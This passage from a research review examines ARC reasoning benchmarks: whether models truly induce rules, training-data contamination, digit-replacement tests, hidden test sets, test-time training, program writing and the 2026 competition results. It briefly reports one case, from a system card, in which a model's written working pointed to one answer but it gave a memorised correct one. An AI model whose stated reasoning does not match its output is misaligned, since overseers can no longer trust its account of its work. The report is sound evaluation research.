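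After writing a correct program, the models still gave wrong answers in 16% of attempts to make a new pair and 10% of attempts to invert the rule, and they misjudged 7% of the individual pairs in the classification test. These figures come from the published counts, pooled over the five models. Each test took place in a fresh conversation, so the model had to infer the rule again without seeing its program. Writing a correct program is therefore strong but imperfect evidence that a model will use the rule correctly next time.

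Some of the failures may occur because a pair that breaks the official rule can still fit another rule that explains the demonstrations. Suppose a classification test for the falling puzzle included a pair in which a cell in the middle row stayed where it was. The official answer would be "invalid", but a model that had inferred a flipping rule from the demonstrations would be justified in accepting the pair.

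The definition test depends just as much on how the designers understand the rule. One ARC puzzle uses 3 by 3 grids in which the position of a grey cell determines the colour of its row. A broader set of generator programs extends this rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions, which nothing in the demonstrations suggests. When the team tested the models' programs on pairs from those generators, only about 3% passed. They used a narrower set for the main results, so a pass there shows that the program works on grids resembling the demonstrations.

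There is also no human score on the five tests. The team expects a person who has understood a rule to pass them all, but people might fail a few too, especially the classification test, where one wrong judgement out of five counts as a failure.

### The new puzzles

No model passed all five tests on more than 8% of the P-ARC puzzles. Ordinary grid accuracy was also 24 to 53 points lower than on the public training puzzles, so the drop is not specific to the new tests. The new puzzles may be harder, since the team places them between the two ARC editions in difficulty, or the public puzzles may have been in the models' training data. The team kept a puzzle if at least one colleague who had not written it could solve it, but did not measure people's success rate or solving time.

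With 50 puzzles and two runs, P-ARC can't distinguish MiniMax's 1% from Kimi's 2%, so it neither confirms nor refutes the reversal between them. On the classification test, a program that always answered "invalid" would score 16.0%, slightly more than MiniMax's 14.0%. Models accepted between 47% and 71% of the wrong grids that the team had collected or designed to look like human mistakes.

### Evidence from inside the model

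All three kinds of test depend on what the model writes. With open-weight models, researchers can also examine the activations that produce the text. As described earlier, Mondorf and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B's activations group puzzles by operation, peaking at 73.4%, where chance is 50%.

The model's activations reflected other parts of the rule less clearly. At the same layer, the figure was 64.5% for the puzzle's concept, such as "Inside and Outside", and 57.7% for the selector, which determines which objects the operation changes. This fits the most common errors LeGris and colleagues found, where the operation was right but the feature that guided it was wrong. The link is only suggestive, since the two studies used different puzzles and neither traced an error to the activations.

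Stronger grouping by operation does not go with higher scores, either.

| Model | Peak grouping by operation | ConceptARC-100 score |
|---|---|---|
| VARC | 86.2% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 73.4% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.4% | 58.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.9% | 45.4% |

VARC's figure comes from a vector it learns for each puzzle, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Even among the language models, though, Qwen3.5-9B groups puzzles slightly better than Gemma but scores far lower.

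The measurements are also somewhat idealised, because they average each puzzle's activations over eight different sets of demonstration pairs, which removes much of the noise a model faces when it sees only one set. The researchers recorded the activations before the model had written any reasoning, so they can't show which rule it finally chose.

The evidence is also correlational, since the researchers did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) did this kind of experiment in other areas. It edited GPT-OSS's internal representations during arithmetic, logic, coding and language tasks, and the model's behavior changed as predicted about 90% of the time. In one case, swapping the positions of two numbers in the model's representation of a sum made it respond as though the prompt had listed them in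 the opposite order.

Mondorf and colleagues suggest the same kind of experiment for grid puzzles. Researchers could give the model a puzzle that recolours objects, shift its activations towards those it has for puzzles that move objects, and check whether the objects in its answer move and keep their colours.

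## Could the model have met the puzzle or its kind in training?

A model can produce a correct grid without working out the rule if the puzzle, or something close to it, was in its training data. Researchers call this contamination, and it is a real possibility for ARC because the 800 public puzzles of the first edition have been online with their answers since 2019.

### Three kinds of exposure

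Contamination can mean three different things, and the falling puzzle illustrates them.

- **A memorised answer.** The model has seen this exact puzzle and its solution, and it reproduces the answer grid.
- **Practice on the rule.** The model has trained on other grids in which coloured cells drop to the bottom row. It recognises the rule in the demonstration pairs and applies it to a test input it has never seen.
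- **General familiarity.** The model has seen many ARC-like puzzles, though none with this rule. It knows the format and the kinds of change that puzzle writers favour.

Each kind raises scores on a different range of puzzles:

| Exposure in training | Published puzzle | New grids, same rule | New rules of a similar kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answer | Higher score | Little effect | Little effect |
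| Practice on the rule | Higher score | Higher score | Little effect |
| General familiarity | Higher score | Higher score | Higher score |

A memorised answer is not evidence of rule induction. A model that had memorised the answer would produce the one the puzzle's author intended, despite the ambiguity between falling and flipping.

If a model practised a puzzle's rule in training, it still has to look at the example pairs and pick that rule from all those it knows, but solving the puzzle doesn't show that it can find a rule it doesn't know. Practice material is easy to get, since Re-ARC, a public collection of programs, generates new grids for all 400 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

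General familiarity counts least against a claim of rule induction, because people also bring expectations to a puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* says the foundation designed the public training puzzles to teach solvers the basic ideas they need. But by Chollet's definition of intelligence, a model that needed thousands of practice puzzles should get less credit than a person who needed none. Familiarity also makes model families harder to compare, since one developer may have used far more ARC-like data than another.

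### What developers have disclosed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, originally said that the company had trained the model on only the public training set of ARC-AGI-1. A correction said that the training data came from a reshuffled mix of the public training and public test puzzles. Opus 4.5's score on either public set could therefore include memorised answers. Anthropic also replaced a chart of public-set scores with results on the semi-private puzzles, which it had not used in training.

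*PotARCin* reports that two other closed models, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, were also trained on ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. It suggests that other leading models have probably had similar exposure.

Test puzzles can also get into training data by accident. Anthropic describes three filters against this. One removes documents that contain at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a test. Another removes documents if more than 40% of their 20-token sequences overlap with a test. The third looks for canary strings, which are distinctive markers that test authors add so developers can find and exclude the text.

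The company found that some material still got through, including rephrased questions, official solutions and model-written answers from AIME, an American mathematics competition. One AIME problem asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. Opus 4.5's working led to 27903/32768, which would give 60,671. The model instead wrote the correct answer, 237, which it had probably memorised.

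ARC puzzles are probably even harder to filter out of training data. Someone can post a puzzle with commas instead of spaces, colour names instead of digits, or the grid turned on its side, and the text would then share few long token sequences with the original.

### Signs of ARC data in a model

When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only grids of digits and did not mention ARC or colours. But the model's reasoning mentioned "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC's viewer uses for those digits. In *ARC Prize 2025*, the foundation concludes that the model's training data must have included a good deal of ARC material. It could not tell whether Google had included the material deliberately, or measure how much it helped.

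Knowing the colour code is good evidence that a model is generally familiar with ARC, but not that it has memorised answers, since it could have learned the code from any discussion of ARC.

Outsiders have also found memorised test material in open-weight models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports a test of how often models could complete a published mathematics problem when given part of it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 showed strong signs of contamination, probably from web pages in their training data. The finding doesn't carry over directly to ARC, but ARC's files are also on the web.

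A similar test would work well on ARC puzzles. The demonstration pairs show the rule but don't determine the test input, which could be any of a huge number of grids. If a model is given only the demonstration pairs of a public puzzle and reproduces the test input exactly, it has almost certainly seen the puzzle before, unless the grid is tiny.

*PotARCin* gives a weaker hint of this kind. In its generation test, where models make up new pairs, scores fell by 3.4 to 7.6 points when the researchers rejected exact matches to a public collection of pairs. The models may have memorised some of those pairs, but they also tended to submit the simplest valid grids, so some matches could be coincidence.

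### Replacing the digits

Changing the symbols in a puzzle should make a memorised answer harder to use. Mirchandani and colleagues tried this in 2023 by replacing the ten digits with ten random tokens from the model's vocabulary, such as "falls", "+#" and "Chev". The rule and the layout stayed the same, but the text no longer matched any published copy.

OpenAI's text-davinci-003 solved 85 of the 800 public puzzles when the grids were written in digits. With random tokens instead, it solved an average of 44 ± 6 across five token sets. If memorised answers caused the whole drop, they would account for nearly half of the original 85 solutions.

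But random tokens also lower scores on material that the model can't have memorised. The same researchers generated new sequence puzzles with rules such as reversing, shifting or repeating the items. The model's accuracy on these fell from 75% to 58% when random tokens replaced the usual ones. With the same proportional loss on ARC, it would have solved about 66 puzzles instead of 44. The difference of 22 might reflect memorised answers, or unfamiliar tokens might lower accuracy more on ARC's longer and harder puzzles. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

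Beger and colleagues ran a similar test on a recent closed model, GPT-5.2. They replaced each digit with a punctuation mark or other symbol, so 0 became an exclamation mark and 3 became an at sign. They ran each version of the public evaluation puzzles twice.

| Public evaluation puzzles | Digits, two runs | Symbols, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

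They conclude that training on ARC has overfitted the model to the digit format, so its usual scores overstate its general ability. This is plausible, but there are other explanations. Models sometimes use the order of the digits as a shortcut, and replacing digits with symbols removes that shortcut even for a model that has never seen an ARC puzzle. Strings of punctuation may also be harder for models to read.

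A better test would make the same swap on unpublished puzzles. If the score fell just as far on those, memorised answers could not explain the drop. GPT-5.2 still solved about 65% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without the usual digits, so most of its success there doesn't depend on them.

### Old puzzles against new ones

Evaluators can also compare a model's scores on published and newly written puzzles. This works only if the two sets are equally hard.

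Mondorf and colleagues tested the same eight open-weight reasoning models on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, and on their new ConceptARC-100. The models averaged 54.4% on the old puzzles and 31.2% on the new ones.

A simple formula shows how much memorisation this gap could represent. Suppose a model knows a share *m* of the published answers and solves the rest at the same rate, *s*, as new puzzles:

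published score = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *s*

With *s* at 31.2% and a published score of 54.4%, *m* is about 34%. Memorization would explain the whole gap only if the models had memorized about a third of the old answers, on average.

The true share is probably much lower, because the new puzzles seem harder. In the original "Count" puzzles, for example, the solver usually shows a number by drawing a separate bar. In ConceptARC-100, the count appears as coloured bars or stripes laid over the input grid, a format the researchers think may be more complex and less common in training data.

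The models also ranked in a similar order on both sets. If some developers had trained on ConceptARC's answers and others had not, the order would probably have changed. This is weak evidence against large differences in contamination between the models, but it can't rule out contamination that helped all of them about equally.

The generator behind ConceptARC-100 could provide a cleaner comparison. It can also express every original ConceptARC puzzle as a program, so researchers could use it to make new grids for the old rules. A model that solved the original grids much more often than the new ones would probably have memorised answers. If it did equally well on both, the gap between ConceptARC and ConceptARC-100 would have to come from the rules, either because those in ConceptARC-100 are harder or because the models had practised the old ones.

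### A private set matched to a public one

Lenton and colleagues tried to make old and new puzzles equally hard. For Continual-ARC, AI agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 98 new rules, each as a program that generates grids. To check that the rules were new, the researchers ran each program on all 1,920 public ARC puzzles. The agents had been told to avoid public puzzles, but six of the 98 rules reproduced at least one, so the researchers dropped those six.

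The remaining rules were slightly easier than the public puzzles for GPT-6 Luna, so the researchers removed rules one at a time until the average scores of Luna and Opus 5.5 on the private rules matched their scores on 50 public puzzles. They kept 50 rules and then tested two open-weight models.

| Model | Private rules | Public puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 26.5% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.5% | 8.5% |

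Luna's and Opus's scores on the two sets are equal by design, so only GLM's and Qwen's scores can be used to check for exposure in training. Neither model scores much higher on the public puzzles. By the formula above, GLM would have memorized less than 1% of the public answers and Qwen about 3%.

This is weak evidence because the samples are small and many of the replies hit the length limit. The margin of error on GLM's difference is at least 10 points, so a model that had memorized a tenth of the answers might show no visible gap.

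For 25 of the 50 public puzzles, the researchers used Re-ARC to generate new grids, so a model could have benefited from practising the rule in training but not from memorising the answer. The other 25 puzzles used their original grids, but each model gave only 26 answers to them. GLM got 6 right and Qwen got 3.

The matching can also hide contamination. If Luna had memorised some public answers, its public score would be too high, and the researchers would have kept easier private rules to match it. Another model that had memorised as much would then score equally on both sets. The comparison can therefore show only whether GLM and Qwen gained more from exposure than Luna did. Opus's scores add little evidence, because it solved 98.5% of both sets.

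Results on a second private set, in the style of ARC-AGI-2, were similar. GLM solved 12% of the private puzzles and 12% of the public ones, and the open-weight Kimi K3 solved 38% of the private ones and 40% of the public ones. The researchers had matched this set using a related model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. No person has tried either set of rules, so their difficulty for people is unknown.

### Hidden test sets

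The best protection against memorised answers is to keep the test puzzles unpublished, as the ARC Prize Foundation does with its private and semi-private sets. In its competitions, teams submit a complete system that runs on the private puzzles without internet access, and they see only a score.

This works only if the model can run on the test machine, so it suits open-weight models. Closed models run on their developers' servers, so the foundation tests them on the semi-private set, which the foundation says carries some risk of leaking. Continual-ARC's private rules carry a similar risk, because outside services ran the models that wrote and solved them.

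Open-weight models also have the advantage that a downloaded copy doesn't change, so it can't have been trained on a puzzle written after its release. A closed model can be updated by its developer at any time. But the competition's limits on hardware and time exclude the largest open-weight models, so scores for those models usually come from the semi-private set, through hosting services.

Memorising the public answers cannot explain progress on ARC, because models score highly on hidden puzzles. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on those of ARC-AGI-2.

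Public scores on ARC-AGI-2 can also be checked against scores on hidden puzzles, because its public and semi-private sets are about equally hard for people. In ARC Prize's tests, Qwen3.8-27B fully solved 33% of the public evaluation puzzles and scored 42.4% on the semi-private ones with partial credit. Partial credit added about 7 points in another test of this model, so its public score would be roughly 40% with partial credit. If both results come from the same reasoning setting, the model did no better on the public puzzles, which it could have seen in training.

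However, hiding the test puzzles doesn't prevent a model from training on similar ones. In *ARC Prize 2025*, the foundation argues that models can now overfit even to a well-kept secret test if its puzzles are too similar to the public ones, and it believes this is happening with both static editions. A developer can generate many ARC-like puzzles without seeing any hidden ones, and some of their rules will probably match hidden rules by chance. The second edition also openly reuses ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which make up 767 of its 1,000 training puzzles and 6 of its 120 public evaluation puzzles, according to Lenton and colleagues.

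The training data would be the most direct evidence, but few developers publish it, even when they release a model's parameters. If the data were available, a text search could find copies of a puzzle but would miss puzzles with the same rule and different grids. To find those, researchers would have to run a program for each rule on every grid pair in the data, as Lenton and colleagues did with the public puzzles.

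## What changes when the model is trained on the puzzle or writes a program?

Competition teams openly train their models on ARC puzzles, and the winning systems of 2024 and 2025 kept training during the test, updating the model's parameters on each hidden puzzle's demonstration pairs before answering it. Other systems have the model write a program for the rule, then run it on the test input. Both methods can raise a model's score well above what it gets from a prompt alone.

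### Test-time training

Test-time training means briefly updating a model on the demonstration pairs of the puzzle it is about to answer. The pairs include correct outputs, so they can serve as training data. A team called the ARChitects used the method to score 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2024. NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, built on their design and won the 2025 competition, according to *ARC Prize 2025*.

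Nguyen and Trinh describe the version of the system that NVARC released. It uses a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, the same grid model whose run-to-run variation they measured. NVARC cut the model's vocabulary to 16 tokens, including one for each colour, and trained it on 3.26 million samples from about 105,000 puzzles, roughly 90% of them synthetic. For each hidden puzzle, the system then does the following:

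1. It makes 128 copies of the demonstration pairs by combining 8 orientations (four rotations, each with or without a mirror image) with 16 ways of swapping the colours.
2. It trains on these copies once. The original parameters stay fixed, and only a smaller set of added parameters, called a LoRA adapter, changes.
3. It gives the updated model the test input in 16 versions, again turned and recoloured.
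4. In each version, it searches for probable answer grids, then undoes the turning and recolouring.
5. It ranks the candidate grids and submits the best two.

The system then resets the adapter and starts the next puzzle. Each puzzle takes about 9 to 23 minutes on one of the competition's graphics processors.

The search in step 4 follows every branch of the answer whose total probability stays above 0.2. Suppose the updated model, on the falling puzzle, gives a probability of 0.6 to the grid in which the cells fall, 0.3 to the grid flipped upside down and 0.1 to the grid with everything moved down two rows. The search keeps the first two grids and drops the third. A model that took the most probable token at each step would return only the falling grid.

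The system ranks candidate grids by the number of times the search found each one, minus a penalty. The penalty is the grid's average negative log-likelihood across eight new versions of the puzzle, so it is small when the model assigns the grid a high probability. If the search found the falling grid 14 times and its penalty was 0.5, it would score 13.5. A flipped grid found 6 times with a penalty of 1.5 would score 4.5 and become the second attempt.

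Rotating the puzzle helps with mistakes that depend on reading order, but the ranking can't correct a wrong rule that the model prefers in every orientation.

The released system averaged 29.0% over four runs on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. When Nguyen and Trinh sampled answers from the same model without test-time training or the search, and had Qwen3.8-27B choose two of them, the score was 10.4%. They ran this version only once, and because it removed both parts together, it doesn't show how much the training alone contributed. In a small test of just the training, the model solved 6 of 30 new synthetic puzzles, up from 2 without it, and 3 of 18 public evaluation inputs, also up from 2.

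Qwen3.8-27B scored only 1.5% in ARC Prize's test when it had to write grids without reasoning first. A small model with the right training and search can therefore write grids directly far better than a general model with almost seven times as many parameters.

### Writing a program

The model can write the rule as code, usually a Python function that turns an input grid into an output grid. Software runs the function on every demonstration input and compares the results with the correct outputs. If they all match, it runs the function on the test input and submits the result. If they don't, it can discard the program or show the model the errors and ask for a correction.

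Here are two programs for the falling puzzle:

```
def fall(grid):
    height, width = len(grid), len(grid[0])
    out = [[0] * width for _ in range(height)]
    for row in grid:
        for x, colour in enumerate(row):
            if colour != 0:
                out[height - 1][x] = colour
    return out

def flip(grid):
    return grid[::-1]
```

Both reproduce the two demonstrations exactly, so running the code can't decide between them.

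Programs that reproduce the demonstrations are usually right on the test input too. Nguyen and Trinh had Qwen3.8-27B write a program after each of its 344 answers to the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles. Of these programs, 98 reproduced every demonstration, and 76 of those (78%) were also right on the test input, compared with 36% of all the grids the model wrote directly. The programs that passed probably came from easier puzzles, but the check still helps a system decide which answer to submit.

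A correct program also avoids slips in copying a large grid. In a test with one attempt per input and a cap of 32,000 tokens, a fine-tuned version of the model solved 41 of 172 inputs with its grids alone. When programs that passed the check took priority over grids, it solved 50, including all of the original 41. Writing the programs took 4.5% of the tokens it generated. The original model used no code in any of its 344 replies until the software prompted it to complete a function, so an ordinary prompt would have missed these solutions.

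The two routes also suit different puzzles. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, trained one set of models to write programs and another to write grids, using the same architecture and training problems. The models that wrote programs did better on puzzles that require exact computation or combine several concepts, while those that wrote grids did better on puzzles that depend on looser perceptual judgements, where the rule may be hard to put into code. Combining the two kinds of model brought the score close to human level on ARC.

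Competition results from that time are consistent with this. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the best systems using only one route scored around 40%, while all the top scores came from systems that combined routes.

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* combines NVARC's system with a program search that uses no neural network. The program search alone scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle. The combination scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. Case and Danger conclude that the combination beats either part alone, but the gain over NVARC's 29.0% average in Nguyen and Trinh's runs is small enough to be run-to-run variation.

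### How far practice carries

Nishat and colleagues studied what small models learn from training on generated puzzles. Each of their programs produced many puzzles from one family, varying the colours, positions and grid sizes but keeping the same kind of rule. They made more than 1,000 training and evaluation runs with three models: Qwen3-1.7B, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen1.5-MoE, and the encoder-decoder model T5Gemma, which reads the whole prompt with one network and writes the answer with another.

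| Accuracy | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen1.5-MoE | T5Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| New puzzles from trained families | 54.4% | 32.8% | 21.1% |
| Best result on ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles | 3.5% | 2.75% | 2.0% |
| Trained on small grids, tested on small | 68.5% | 53.1% | 64.4% |
| Trained on small grids, tested on large | 24.3% | 12.7% | 5.9% |
| Trained on large grids, tested on large | 65.0% | 42.4% | 33.9% |
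| Trained on large grids, tested on small | 51.4% | 36.4% | 45.0% |
| One demonstration pair | 36.7% | 20.1% | 43.6% |
| Four demonstration pairs | 51.9% | 30.6% | 23.4% |
| Model writes the grid | 44.3% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Model writes a program | 52.3% | 59.0% | 16.1% |

Qwen3-1.7B solved 54.4% of the new puzzles from families it had trained on, but at most 3.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. The evaluation puzzles have different rules and may also be harder, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of new rules alone. On the new puzzles, Qwen3-1.7B did well on about 50 of 191 families and scored near zero on many others.

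The grid-size test is a cleaner comparison because the families stayed the same. Small grids were at most 15 by 15 and large ones more than 16 by 16. Qwen3-1.7B trained on small grids scored 44 points lower on large grids than on small ones. When trained on large grids, it scored only about 14 points lower on small grids than on large ones. A model that had learned a general form of the rule should have done about as well at both sizes, apart from extra errors in writing out larger grids.

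More demonstration pairs helped the two Qwen models and hurt T5Gemma. Longer prompts may have caused T5Gemma's decline because its context window is about 8,000 tokens, compared with about 32,000 for Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-1.7B was best at writing grids, but Qwen1.5-MoE was best at writing programs. Python may have helped because it limits a model to rules that code can express, and many ARC rules can be written as short programs.

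Nishat and colleagues warn against treating these results as a comparison of architectures. The study tests only one model per architecture, and the three models also differ in training data, tokeniser, context window and size.

Nguyen and Trinh found a similar limit when they trained NVARC's model on 36,000 synthetic puzzles from 72 rule programs, along with about 1,100 real ones. After training, the model solved 148 of 240 new puzzles from the same 72 programs, up from 14, but on real evaluation puzzles it solved 8 of 47 inputs, down from 9.

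Training on real ARC puzzles worked better. Nguyen and Trinh trained the released model on the public puzzles from both editions, and its average on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 29.0% to 31.7%. When they added 95,993 synthetic puzzles to the training set, the model scored 28.6% in a single run. The synthetic grids were larger than real ones, and their colours had no fixed meaning, which may be why they didn't help.

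### Small networks trained from scratch

Some systems don't use a pretrained language model. VARC, the network of about 18 million parameters that Mondorf and colleagues trained on ConceptARC-100, processes each grid as an image. During training it learns a separate list of numbers, called an embedding, for each of the 1,600 puzzles. To answer a test input, it combines the input with that puzzle's embedding, so it has to train on a new puzzle's demonstration pairs before it can attempt the puzzle.

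VARC scored 17.6% when trained on three pairs per puzzle. When the researchers generated 24 pairs per puzzle and retrained it, it got 77.4% of the test inputs right, which is higher than any language model's score on the test. However, the language models had only three pairs per puzzle in their prompts.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with about 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer. It scored 7.4% on ConceptARC-100. *ARC Prize 2025* reports 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 for the same design. Mondorf and colleagues left out rotated and recoloured copies, test-time training and multiple guesses because they wanted to measure what the networks learned from the pairs themselves. The puzzles also differ, so the gap between 7.4% and 45% can't be attributed to any one of these choices.

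CompressARC, which won third prize for papers in the 2025 competition, trains a new network of 76,000 parameters from scratch on each puzzle, taking about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Because each network is trained on only one puzzle, it can't have memorised answers or learned rules from other puzzles, although its designers built some knowledge of grids into it. A score of about 20% on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore possible without language, pretraining or a large model.

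### One model under different procedures

The table shows the main steps by which Nguyen and Trinh raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles within the competition's time limit.

| Change from the previous row | Score |
|---|---|
| Original model, two attempts of up to 64,000 tokens | 26.8% |
| Fine-tuned model, two attempts of up to 32,000 tokens | 28.2% |
| One request per attempt instead of two, and faster software | 33.6% |
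| A program after each grid | 37.2% |
| Lower-precision weights and extra repair attempts | 36.3% |
| First attempt of up to 48,000 tokens | 37.1% |
| First attempt of up to 56,000 tokens, started for every input before any second attempt | 44.0% |

Fine-tuning used 1,036 pieces of the model's own reasoning that had led to correct grids on public puzzles. The score rose by 1.4 points, though this step also changed the length limit and the randomness of the sampling. The other 15.8 points came from running the fine-tuned model differently. Only the first and last of these later changes produced gains larger than run-to-run variation could easily explain, but the total gain is about three times that size.

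Previously, when the model reached its limit, the software sent a second request for the answer, and the system had to process all the earlier reasoning again. Putting the limit inside the software that runs the model removed the second request and increased the number of finished attempts per hour by 38% in a test on 40 puzzles. In an earlier run that asked for a program in a separate request, the score fell from 26.8% to 21.4%, and reprocessing took about 1.8 of the twelve hours.

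The score still depends on the model's weights, and fine-tuning can lower it. Another fine-tuned version, trained partly on reasoning from other companies' models, scored 29.0% under the same procedure that gave 44.0%. It also tended to finish its reasoning later, so the 56,000-token limit may have cut off more of its answers. Nguyen and Trinh didn't test whether the weights or the token limit caused the lower score.

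In another experiment, they trained the model on explanations of rules, most of them for synthetic puzzles. It solved 9 of 172 public inputs, compared with 37 for the version trained on its own reasoning. Of its 172 replies, 149 began with "Solution summary." and none of those was correct. The model had probably learned to state a rule without first looking for one.

Scoring only two attempts also misses some answers that the model can produce. Nguyen and Trinh gave their best fine-tuned version between 8 and 22 attempts at each public input. Of 45 inputs from puzzles it had not trained on, it solved 21 at least once, compared with an average of 16 under a two-attempt schedule. The 21 isn't a fair score, because no method identified which attempt to submit.

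Changes in procedure also raise closed models' scores. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the company Poetiq raised Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% on ARC-AGI-2 with software that repeatedly checks and refines the model's answers. The cost rose from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. One of them let the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves.

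### The 2026 competition

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* gives the 2026 target as 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, within limits on hardware and time. Four teams passed it. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, compared with NVARC's 24.03% a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score and says that Chen won the Grand Prize. The winning systems are open source and can run offline. ARC Prize will not use ARC-AGI-2 in another official competition.

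Two teams' work with one open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, shows how much of a competition score can come from the system around the model. Nguyen and Trinh used it without any fine-tuning. These are some of their scores on the semi-private puzzles:

| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort, standard software, full model | 8.6% |
| Highest effort, faster software, full model | 25.0% |
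| A quarter of the experts removed | 32.6% |
| More experts removed, timeout fault fixed | 44.2% |
| A few experts restored, new prompt, programs reused across test inputs, new schedule | 53.3% |
| A tool for checking programs, with a smaller token budget on some puzzles | 56.7% |

Removing parts of the model helped because it freed memory, which let the graphics processors work on more attempts at once and left fewer puzzles unanswered. In a separate test without the twelve-hour limit, the model got 87 of 246 attempts right with a quarter of its experts removed and 78 with all of them, so the removal did no measurable harm.

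The timeout fault made the software stop any attempt that ran longer than two hours and restart it from the beginning. At about 10 tokens per second, a 96,000-token attempt takes nearly three hours, so the longest attempts could never finish. Rewriting the prompt to state each grid's size and put each row on its own line raised accuracy by about 5 points in offline tests.

The checking tool ran the model's program on the demonstrations and reported which cells were wrong, at most twice per input. The last two setups in the table differ by only 3.4 points, so the tool's effect is uncertain.

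Frieder's program-writing agents reached 87.22% with the same model and limits on the public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private puzzles. Frieder compressed the model and trained it to work well in compressed form. One submission used weights that had been trained further with reinforcement learning on the agents' own work. Some of the 30-point gap from Nguyen and Trinh's result may therefore come from different weights, and the rest from the procedure.

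An ARC score therefore measures a model together with its procedure, which includes the prompt, the reasoning effort, the token limits, the number of attempts, any tools and any training on the puzzle. Few-shot prompting is usually a weak procedure, so an open-weight model's low score under it may greatly understate what its weights can do with more help. The model that scored 8.6% in the first row of the table later solved most of the same puzzles.

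Crediting the model alone with a competition system's score is the opposite mistake. NVARC scored 29.0% using a 4-billion-parameter model, but the same model scored 10.4% without the training and search, even with a larger model choosing its answers. The 29.0% therefore doesn't show that a model of that size can work out rules from a prompt.
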